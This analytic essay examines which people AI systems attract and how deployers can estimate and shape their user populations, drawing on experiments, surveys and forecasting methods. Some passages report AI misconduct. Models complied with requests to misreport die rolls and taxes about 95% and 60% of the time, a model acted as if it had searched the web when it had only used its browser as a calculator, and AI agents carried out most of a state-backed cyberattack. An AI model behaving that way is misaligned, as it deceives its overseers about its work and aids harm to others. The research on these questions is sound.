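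This suggests that misuse gathers where access is cheap and supervision is weak, but it doesn't show which matters more, because open models offer both and people who buy resold access may want to hide their identity or just get a discount. The NCSC gave no figures for how many attackers use each kind of model. Even if 70% of them used open models, that would show a special preference only if the share were lower among similar programmers with honest purposes.

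Attackers also care about what a model can do. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, describes a Chinese-backed group that used Anthropic's Claude, with AI agents carrying out 80–90% of each operation. Well-funded, skilled attackers may accept a higher risk of being caught to use a better model.

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they detect, but each company sees only its own users and catches only some of the malicious ones. Suppose one company has 100 malicious users and catches 80, while another has 500 and catches 50. The first will report more misuse, although the second has five times as many malicious users. The maker of an open model may have nothing to report, because it can't see what people do with their copies.

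Most of the rise in attacks may come from existing attackers doing more. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. In its November statement, the agency said the automated tools gave typical attackers "no new capability". But when attacks take less effort, task expansion can follow, with attackers targeting victims they would previously have skipped, just as AI made it worthwhile to send curl reports that were unlikely to earn a reward.

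The size of the rise is uncertain. The NCSC says these tools are noisy, meaning defenders can easily detect them. If defenders detect a larger share of AI attacks than of ordinary ones, reported attacks could grow faster than actual attacks.

### When a company bans them

When one system refuses or restricts users, they may move to another, which is called displacement. A company that bans an attacker usually can't see what that person does next, so its records will make the ban look more effective than it was.

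Suppose 100 attackers use a strong commercial model and each causes 10 units of harm. The company bans them all. Of these, 70 switch to a weaker open model and cause 6 units each, while the other 30 continue without AI and cause 2 units each. Total harm falls by 52%, from 1,000 units to 480, but the company would conclude from its own records that it had eliminated the problem.

A ban can therefore reduce harm even if it pushes attackers to another system. With these figures, it would still cut harm by 40% if everyone switched to the open model. It could increase harm if, for instance, the open model helped with requests that the commercial one had refused. The benefit of a ban shrinks as open models improve. If the open model were as useful to attackers as the commercial one, only the 30 who gave up on AI would cause less harm, and the total would fall by 24%.

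### Attraction is not success

A system can attract people who want to do harm without helping them succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much AI helped beginners with laboratory skills that have both beneficial and harmful uses. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

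Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

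AI seemed to help somewhat. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so a small reduction is possible, but a very large improvement is unlikely.

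AI helped beginners far more with work on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them, as with the patients in Bean and colleagues' trial. Laboratory work also takes practical skill, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

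During the laboratory trial, participants who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. So a system's reputation can attract people who will get little from it, and counting people who ask for dangerous help will overstate the danger if most of them would fail.

But the trial is a poor guide to the risk today. AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025, and people have had more practice with it. The participants were also paid volunteers whom the researchers assigned to a group, whereas someone who seeks out AI to do harm might be more determined or already have relevant training. On the other hand, the researchers provided a laboratory and materials, which such a person would have to find.

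### Letting a machine do the lying

Some people who would not cheat on their own will cheat with a machine's help. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls. Each roll paid the reported number in cents, so a person who saw a one could earn five cents more by reporting a six. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to use one of three methods to instruct a simple computer program to report the rolls for them.

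| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
| By telling the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing the example data that trained the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who tells a program to report every roll of one as a six can't easily deny what they are doing. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can deny it more easily, because the program works out how to cheat.

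The 15% is hard to interpret because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest 14% of the time. Some may have turned the dial partway without thinking much about what would happen. But the main findings also held when the researchers looked at the size of the numbers reported, and a follow-up with different dial labels gave similar results.

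The effect was smaller when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they usually do with chatbots. In a later experiment with 390 people, about a quarter of the written instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as when people had to spell out rules. The experiment found no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. In a similar experiment about tax, people told machines to declare 83% of their income and humans to declare 85%. The 15% figure is more relevant to AI agents that people give a goal, such as raising profits, without specifying how to achieve it.

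The bigger difference was in how often assistants complied. When people asked for full cheating, human assistants complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Köbis and colleagues found that AI models complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Harm can therefore rise even if nobody becomes less scrupulous. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions greatly reduced the models' compliance. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often or less often.

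These experiments involved a few cents and no risk of punishment, and misreporting a die roll had no obvious victim. The tax experiment was more realistic because the tax went to the Red Cross, but people who cheat on a real tax return have much more to gain and lose. Delegation can also have the opposite effect. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people were more generous when they acted through artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss.

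### Do dishonest people prefer machines?

Köbis and colleagues also ran a version in which 596 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of instruction was available, although the researchers had expected the vaguer instructions to attract more people by making it easier to cheat with a clear conscience. Those who chose to delegate were about as honest as those who had no choice. They would have cheated more if dishonest people had been much keener to delegate. So the method of giving instructions seems to have changed people's behaviour without attracting a much less honest group.

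Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, did find selection. They paid people in Zurich for each successful coin toss they reported, and nobody could check the reports. People who reported to a person on a call claimed about 8% of their unsuccessful tosses as successes, while those who filled in an online form claimed 23%. People who reported to an automated voice cheated about as much as those who used the form.

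The researchers then had a new group report the results of ten tosses and choose whether to report the next ten by call or by form. People were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional success they claimed in the first round. Cheats' preference for the form is probably stronger than this figure suggests, because some people who reported many successes were just lucky.

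The machine in the Zurich study was an ordinary form, not AI. The study's result is compatible with that of Köbis and colleagues' experiment because participants faced different choices. In Köbis and colleagues' experiment, nobody had to face another person, whether they delegated or not. In Zurich, choosing the machine meant avoiding a human listener. Dishonest people may care more about avoiding a witness than about having a machine cheat for them. If so, a company that replaces its claims staff with a chatbot should expect more false claims, and one that offers both should expect dishonest customers to prefer the chatbot.

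Selection could also increase as people gain experience. After both delegating such tasks and doing them themselves, 74% of participants in Köbis and colleagues' later experiments said they would rather do them themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants. If people act on it, those who continue to delegate will be less honest on average.

### Lonely people and companion chatbots

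Vulnerable people may seek out AI for companionship rather than to cheat or attack anyone. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI affects people's social lives, or something else explains the link.

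Selection alone could produce a large difference in loneliness between users and non-users. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others use AI as a companion. That makes 325 users, close to the share in the survey. Of these users, 150 (46%) are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users, even though AI has had no effect on anyone. If AI then cured the loneliness of one in ten lonely users, 42% of users would still be lonely. The survey's finding is compatible with AI helping its users, harming them or making no difference.

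Most of these users have at least one strong in-person friendship. About 93% of the young people had one, and even if all the others used AI as a companion, roughly four fifths of companion users would still have such a friendship. But people who had online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, so it may attract those who already socialise online.

Experiments and studies that follow people over time provide better evidence. *Do AI Companions Make Loneliness Worse?* (Moen, 2026), written for a company that sells a wellness app, reviews both kinds. In short experiments, chatting with a companion bot reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking with a human did. In a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults, people who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier, and lonelier people tended to use chatbots more.

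These findings are compatible, since someone could feel better after every conversation and still end the year lonelier if the conversations replaced evenings with friends. The year-long study also suggests that selection and a harmful effect could reinforce each other, because a person who becomes lonelier may then use the chatbot more.

The evidence for long-term harm is weaker than the evidence for short-term relief, because people in the 12-month study chose how much to use a chatbot. Someone who moves to a new city might start talking to one in the first week and feel lonelier over the following months as old friendships fade. Use would then predict loneliness without causing it. The short experiments avoid this problem, but they can't show what happens after months of use.

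In a trial, researchers could recruit people who want a companion chatbot, give one to a randomly chosen half for a year, and ask the rest to wait. They should measure how much time both groups spend with friends and how lonely they feel. They could also ask a random selection of existing heavy users to stop for a month, since chatbots may affect them differently from newcomers.

### A small share of a very large number

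General assistants also attract people in crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

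At that scale, rare mistakes affect many people. If 1% of the 1.2 million received a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people every week. A typical user would never notice the problem, and a test with a few thousand ordinary conversations might not include any relevant ones.

Small errors in detection can also greatly affect the estimate. If an automated check wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who show no signs of suicidal intent, it would flag about 800,000 people by mistake, two thirds of the 1.2 million. The check would also miss people who hide their distress, so the true number could be higher or lower.

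We can't tell from these figures whether people in crisis are more likely than others to use ChatGPT. A product with 800 million users will have many users in crisis even if such people are no more likely than anyone else to use it. To find out, we would need to know what share of similar non-users are in crisis in a given week. To judge ChatGPT's effect on users in crisis, we would also need to know whether they would otherwise have talked to a friend, called a helpline or told nobody.

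A companion app could have a much higher share of users in crisis than ChatGPT but far fewer of them in total. If 2% of an app's million weekly users showed signs of suicidal intent, that would be 20,000 people, compared with the roughly 1.2 million that OpenAI's estimate implies for ChatGPT. A safety effort aimed only at the apps with the highest shares would miss most of the people who need help.

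## How can a deployer estimate who will use a system and for what?

OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal intent because it already had their conversations. Before a release, a deployer has no such record and usually relies on a test with a small panel of people. That test can give a badly wrong forecast even if the deployer measures every result correctly.

### A panel of the wrong people

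Suppose a company plans to sell a phone app that guides people through home electrical repairs. It tests the app on volunteers, and an electrician checks each job for dangerous faults. Experienced users do 80% of the jobs and leave a fault in 1% of them. Novices do the other 20% and leave a fault in 5%.

| Who does the jobs | Calculation | Jobs with a dangerous fault |
|---|---|---|
| The panel: 80% experienced, 20% novices | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% | 1.8% |
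| Real customers: 40% experienced, 60% novices | 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% | 3.4% |
| The same customers, but half of the novices try harder jobs, with a 10% fault rate | 0.4 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% | 4.9% |

The rate in the last row is 2.7 times the company's forecast, even though the app is the same in every row and each group does the simple jobs exactly as well as in the test.

Real data can mislead in the same way. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. Researchers often treat it as a sample of ordinary use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared it with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot ones. Among the most active Copilot users, the share was still only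 8.9%.

### Reweighting the results

If the company knows what mix of customers to expect, it can correct the forecast by reweighting. Each group's weight is its expected share of real use divided by its share of the panel. Experienced users get a weight of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and novices get 0.6/0.2, or 3. In a panel of 1,000 jobs, the 8 faults by experienced users then count as 4 and the 10 faults by novices count as 30. The total is 34 faults per 1,000 jobs, the correct rate of 3.4%.

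The corrected figure is imprecise because most of it comes from only 10 faults. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.2%. If novices had done 600 of the 1,000 jobs, the interval would have been about 2.3% to 4.5%. So it is worth recruiting many people from the groups most likely to come to harm.

Reweighting can't correct for a group or task that is missing from the test. If nobody on the panel tried a harder job, the company has no result to reweight, and it would forecast 3.4% however many people it tested. At best, it can give a range, which only a test of harder jobs can narrow. If harder jobs make up 30% of the total and their fault rate is between 5% and 20%, the overall rate is between 3.4% and 7.9%.

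Reweighting also fails if the people sampled in a category differ from the customers in that category. Reweighting WildChat by how active its users were would not fix its excess of programming, because even its light users program a lot. A novice who volunteers to test a repair app may be more patient than one who downloads it after losing power.

### Why the population won't stay still

Even an accurate count of today's customers can go out of date, because changing a product changes who uses it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied models that change the data they are used on. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer will probably default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives an example of people responding deliberately, in which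 customers rearrange their finances to get a better credit score.

Write *θ* for the model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the cases it meets once it is in use. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *θ*\* performatively stable if

*θ*\* = the *θ* that gives the lowest average loss on *D*(*θ*\*)

where loss measures how badly the model does on each case. In other words, the model is the best one for the population that it brings about itself, so retraining on new data would not change it.

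For example, the repair app might offer guidance that novices like and experienced users find tedious. With no guidance, 30% of customers would be novices, and every 10 points of guidance raises that share by 5 percentage points. Each month, the company sets the points of guidance to match the previous month's percentage of novices. It starts with 20 points because 20% of its panel are novices. In the first month, 40% of customers are novices, so the company raises the guidance to 40 points. The share of novices then rises to 50%, 55% and 57.5% over the next three months, and eventually settles at 60%, because 60 points of guidance attracts 60% novices. A forecast based on the first month's customers would have put the share at 40%, which is also too low.

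Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles quickly if the population responds mildly enough and the loss function has a suitable shape. Otherwise, it may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports, more generally, that any continuously learning algorithm will reach stability if it does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model in hindsight, however the population responds.

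A stable model isn't necessarily the one with the lowest loss on the people it attracts. Suppose novices leave a fault in 5% of jobs with the guidance and 8% without it. At the stable point, the overall fault rate is 3.4%. Removing the guidance would raise it to 5.2% if the customers stayed the same. But some novices would stop using the app, which would reduce their share to 30% and the overall rate to 3.1%. A company that cared only about its own fault rate would therefore remove the guidance, making the app worse for novices. Whether that prevents any faults depends on whether the novices who stop using the app hire an electrician or do the wiring without help.

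### When users choose between systems

Other models include several competing services. In Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, people gradually move to the service that works best for them, and each service improves for the people it already has. In the outcomes that last, each group uses a single service. The groups can also be types of task, so one chatbot might end up being used for creative writing and another for homework.

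This can serve users well, but it leaves each service with little data about everyone else. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) added people who stick with a favourite service whatever its quality. If people choose this way at least half the time, a service can become excellent for its own users and arbitrarily bad for the rest of the population, even when one model could suit everyone. The service gets no data from the people it serves badly, so it can't improve for them.

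A deployer therefore can't reliably predict from its records what would happen if a rival closed, raised its prices or banned some of its users. The theory is less convincing about safety, because it assumes people can tell which service is better for them. Someone who can't see a wiring fault may choose the app that finishes fastest.

### The average user and the marginal user

Deployers usually know the average user best, but a price cut or a new ability brings in marginal users. Suppose 200 of an app's 10,000 users leave a dangerous fault, and after a price cut brings in 2,000 more users, the number who do rises to 300. The average rate has risen only from 2% to 2.5%, but if the existing users behave as before, the newcomers' rate is 5%.

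New users can differ from existing users in either direction. Between April and September 2024, the share of Copilot tasks that involved generating text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, while the share that were simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2%. Most of the shift came from new users who had different habits from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson followed nearly 12,000 individual users and found that their habits barely changed.

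New Claude users seem to have brought simpler tasks. Anthropic (2026) reports that personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of use between November 2025 and February 2026, as more casual users signed up. Part of the change was seasonal, because some students were on holiday and coursework fell.

A deployer can't reliably estimate who will use one product from who uses another. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that women and older people were more likely to adopt a shopping site's assistant, the reverse of the usual pattern for general-purpose AI tools.

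The population can change quickly too. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a tool for searching and summarising patients' records. In the 302 days before a hospital system opened it to everyone, 867 people started using it, and another 1,768 started in the next 29 days. Within a month, the early users, whose habits the hospital knew best, made up only a third of the total.

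### Releasing by lottery

A staged release usually starts with whoever signs up first, so it mainly measures the keenest people, and a lottery is more informative. Suppose 10,000 households join a waiting list for the repair app, and the company invites a random half. Two months later, 2,000 of the 5,000 invited households have used it. Inspectors find new dangerous faults in 90 of the invited homes, 60 of which had used the app, and in 50 of the uninvited homes.

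The company's own records would show 60 faults among 2,000 users, or 3%. The lottery shows that the app caused only about 40 of them, because without it the invited homes, users and non-users together, would have had about 50 faults, like the homes that weren't invited. The 40 include faults from jobs people took on only because they had the app. This estimate assumes that an invitation makes no difference to people who don't use the app.

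The company could also vary the price at random to see who joins at each price. Adding the two-step design from the earlier section would show how much of the difference comes from selection and how much from changed behaviour.

A lottery covers only people who have heard of the product and want it now. It can't show who will sign up after a newspaper article appears or a rival raises its prices. It is also expensive, since the company has to follow up with many people who never became customers.

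### Asking what people would otherwise have done

A survey is a cheaper way to learn what people would do without the system. Just before a job, the company could ask them whether they would otherwise hire an electrician, do it alone or leave it undone. Asking beforehand is better because someone who has just fixed a socket may feel sure they could have managed without help.

A deployer can't determine from usage records who will use a system and for what. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had lacked visibility into Claude's effects outside people's sessions and described a survey it had launched in April to learn more.

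People may misjudge what they would have done without the app, and those who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. A deployer can check the survey's results by also inviting households by lottery. If half of the app's users say they would otherwise have hired an electrician, the uninvited households should hire noticeably more electricians than the invited ones.

### Reading usage without reading conversations

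After release, a deployer can learn from conversations what people are trying to do. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a system that uses AI to group conversations by topic and report overall patterns, so that no person has to read them. They applied it to a million conversations with Claude. A deployer could use such a system to discover tasks it never thought to test.

It is much harder to learn from conversations whether the help worked. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had AI models rate about 27,000 WildChat conversations for the user's skill with AI and for signs of failure. In their main analysis, they found failures in 64% of conversations with the most skilled users and 24% of those with the least skilled. But skilled users brought harder tasks, and they often noticed when something went wrong. Most of the least skilled users' failures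 were invisible, meaning that the conversation seemed to end well but the person didn't get what they needed.

About 59% of the skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled. A deployer that counted only visible failures would find them in about 38% of the skilled users' conversations and 3% of the least skilled users'. It would conclude that the skilled users failed 13 times as often, when the true ratio was under three. Even the AI raters can't detect a failure that leaves no trace in the text, such as a loose wire.

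Records also leave out people who have stopped using the product. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 4 points after accounting for the task, model and country. The longer-term users may have learned from experience or been more capable from the start. Early users who did badly may also have left.

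### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A deployer that already has users can test a new model on the messages those users sent the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

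When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. Its estimates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming no change. Its worst error was for cases where a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and there were 35.2.

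Most of the large errors arose because the test set-up didn't match the live product. With a perfect set-up, changes in what people asked would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. This suggests that the population shifts only modestly between similar versions of one product. We can infer little from it about a new product or a big new ability, and Williams and colleagues caution against applying their results to sudden jumps in what models can do. They also left out business customers and conversations with file attachments.

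A company with no users could start from public conversations, such as those in WildChat. Estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data. With either dataset, the method measures how the model misbehaves in conversations people have already had. It can't show which new tasks people will try or whether anyone will get hurt.

### Estimating rare events

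If the repair app's panel does 1,000 jobs without an electrocution, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or about 3,000 electrocutions in a million jobs.

A deployer can learn more about harmful answers by asking the same question many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability *p* that each test question produces a harmful answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet. Among the riskiest questions, −log(−log *p*) tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. Fitting a line to the ten riskiest test questions gives a forecast for a much larger number of questions.

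Suppose the riskiest of every 100 questions to the repair app gets dangerous advice 0.01% of the time, and the riskiest of every 1,000 gets it 0.1% of the time. Extending the line gives 0.56% for the riskiest of 10,000 and 2.1% for the riskiest of 100,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Such forecasts are accurate enough to show that a danger deserves attention, but too rough to estimate the number of injuries.

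The method also assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same mix, so it can predict what happens when the same kinds of people ask 100 times as many questions, but not when different kinds of people start using the system.

Brute-force sampling takes a lot of compute. To get reliable examples of rare behaviours from a small model, *PosteriorBench* (2026) sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then reweighting the results to correct for it.

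Suppose 1% of conversations look risky, and a deployer checks 5,000 of those and 5,000 others. It finds 50 harmful replies in the first group and none in the second. The risky-looking conversations then contribute 1% of 1%, or 1 harmful reply per 10,000 conversations overall. But finding none among the 5,000 others is compatible with a rate of up to about 6 per 10,000, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the conversations that looked safe.

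### Simulated users

Simulating users with AI models is cheap and can expose obvious faults before anyone is at risk. However, simulated users are often unrealistic, as the simulated patients in the earlier section were. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people acting as customers of an airline or a shop. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and rarely got annoyed, so the AI agent serving them succeeded more often than it did with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

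*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that played the customer could raise an agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. On tasks where the agent succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39% of American participants. On tasks where it always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 31% of people. The second gap may be partly due to chance, since the researchers ran each simulation only five times.

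Simulations were also less accurate for some groups. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A deployer that relied on simulation could overlook the people its system serves worst.

A more basic limit is that the company has to specify which users the simulator imitates. It can ask for 60% novices, but it needs another source for that figure.

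### How drug regulators test self-selection

Sellers of non-prescription drugs face a similar problem, because no doctor decides who takes the drugs. *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a well-developed way to test whether people can judge if a drug suits them.

Participants read the label and answer an open question such as "Is it okay for you to use this medication?", and an interviewer asks why. They give their medical history only afterward, because asking for it earlier could hint at the right answer. The researchers then check the decision against that history, and sometimes against a laboratory test or physical examination.

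The results go into a table with four cells. This example uses invented numbers for a drug that is unsuitable for 100 of 1,000 participants.

| | Drug is suitable | Drug is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses to take it | 810 | 40 |
| Chooses not to | 90 | 60 |

87% of people choose correctly, and the drug suits 95% of those who choose to take it. But 40% of the people who shouldn't take it would. If the drug could seriously harm them, the 40% figure matters most. The FDA expects researchers to decide in advance which measure to use and what level counts as success.

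The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above the target. If the target is 85% and 90 of 100 people who shouldn't take the drug choose correctly, the study fails, because the interval starts at about 83%. With 360 of 400, it would pass. The FDA recommends, when necessary, recruiting more people who shouldn't take the drug. It also recommends including enough people who have trouble reading.

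The FDA also warns against using purchase decisions as a substitute, because people may decide based on price or buy for someone else in the household. A correct answer also doesn't show that a person will use the drug properly. FDA training slides list separate studies of whether people understand the label, choose correctly, follow the directions and can handle the product. If a label isn't enough, a manufacturer may have to add another safeguard, under a rule the FDA finalised in *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024).

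An AI deployer could copy most of this method. The main difficulty is that a general assistant has countless possible uses, whereas a drug has a few approved ones, so a study of an assistant can cover only the uses the deployer has thought of. Participants also read the label because researchers ask them to, which makes them more careful than many customers. The study shows who would choose correctly, but not how many people of each kind will use the product.

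### Putting the methods in order

The company with the repair app could combine these methods as follows. All the results are invented.

1. **List users, jobs and alternatives.** The company lists novices and experienced users, simple jobs such as replacing a socket, and harder ones such as work inside the fuse box. It includes jobs the app isn't meant for, and notes what people would do without it.

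2. **Test self-selection.** It shows the app's store page to 400 people whose wiring is too old for a safe repair, and asks whether they could use the app for their job. Then it asks about their homes and sends an electrician to check. If 120 wrongly say yes, the description has failed for 30% of them.

3. **Measure harm for each combination.** Simulated users help find obvious bugs first. Real people then work on practice boards with no current, and the company recruits additional novices and sets plenty of harder jobs. The fault rates are 1% for experienced users, 5% for novices on simple jobs and 10% for novices on harder ones. It also asks the model its riskiest questions thousands of times.

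4. **Forecast for several populations.** If those three groups do 60%, 35% and 5% of the jobs, the fault rate will be about 2.9%. If they do 40%, 30% and 30%, it will be 4.9%. The company records both forecasts and decides before the launch what result would make it stop.

5. **Release by lottery and ask about alternatives.** Electricians leave faults in 0.5% of fuse-box jobs and unaided novices in 20%. With the app's 10%, the app prevents faults on these jobs only if fewer than about 51% of the novices would have hired an electrician. The company estimates that share from people's answers and checks it against what uninvited households actually do.

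6. **Look for what the list missed.** A privacy-preserving analysis shows that people have started asking about chargers for electric cars. Nobody tested that job, so the company returns to step 3 instead of applying the rate for sockets.

7. **Measure the newcomers separately.** After a price cut, monthly jobs rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and faults from 42 to 72. If existing customers haven't changed, the newcomers' rate is 6%, although the average is only 4.8%. If another price cut would bring in 500 more jobs, the company should expect at least 30 more faults if the trend continues, and not the 24 that the average implies. It can test that forecast by offering the lower price to a random group first.

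## Which measures change who uses a system and what they try?

Once a deployer has estimated who will use its system and for what, it can try to change both. It can discourage some people from joining, stop users from attempting some tasks, or get users to take more care. Most tests so far involve cars and measure how much care drivers take. There is much less evidence about how to change who joins.

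### Names and advertising

Many people know a system's name before they know anything else about it. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone in 2018 about what was safe to do while using partial automation. Each driver answered questions about two of five systems, chosen at random, and was told only their names. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought it was fine to nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

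Some of these drivers had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so its reputation may explain part of the gap. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, avoided this problem by inventing names. They taught 90 drivers to use a Cadillac with Super Cruise. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed what the system could do, while the other half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same basic safety information.

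According to New Jersey 101.5's *AAA study drivers too willing to abandon responsibility to technology*, 42% of the AutonoDrive group felt comfortable with distracting activities such as eating or talking on a handheld phone, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports that the AutonoDrive group also spent more time with their hands off the wheel on a 31-mile motorway trip. They were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control.

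The experiment can't show whether an ambitious name attracts riskier buyers, because the researchers assigned the names at random. The name and the emphasis also changed together, so changing the name alone might have little effect.

Training that drivers find useful can also make them less careful. Drivers who received a demonstration on the road found their training more useful than those given a printed guide or a video. But they kept their hands and feet away from the controls the most and were the least likely to respond promptly when the system handed back control.

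Regulators can act against a misleading name. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in its marketing was misleading. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving".

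### Features, prices and entry checks

A product's features can also affect who buys it. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) describes a survey of more than 1,000 drivers. Some of the drivers who wanted lane centring preferred to keep their hands on the wheel or didn't mind either way. About two thirds of this group were willing to buy a hands-on system, while under half were willing to buy one that worked hands-free. More than three quarters of those who preferred hands-free said they would buy either version.

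Suppose 600 of 1,000 interested drivers are in the first group and 400 prefer hands-free. If 45% of the first group and 75% of the second would buy a hands-free car, it would get 570 buyers, 53% of whom prefer hands-free. A hands-on car would get 700 buyers, 43% of whom prefer hands-free. Some people who preferred hands-free said they wanted to do other things while driving, so the hands-free car might attract more drivers who want to do that. But others thought it would make driving safer, and people don't always buy what they say they would in a survey.

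Raising the price is a less precise measure, because it may drive away either the safest users or the riskiest. It also drives away people who use the system because they can't afford the alternative, such as those who ask a chatbot about symptoms instead of paying for a doctor.

An eligibility check can target risk more directly, but some of its results will be wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are unsuitable, and a check screens out 80% of them but also 10% of the rest. That excludes 160 unsuitable people and 80 suitable ones, so a third of those excluded could have used the system safely. If the check only requires applicants to tick a box, it won't exclude anyone who is willing to lie.

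A rule that only professionals may use a system is harder to evade if the deployer verifies their licences. The rule won't prevent every mistake, since none of the 44 professional developers in the earlier Copilot experiment wrote a fully secure solution. It also takes help away from everyone else, which is hard to justify where professionals are scarce.

### Limits, refusals and referrals

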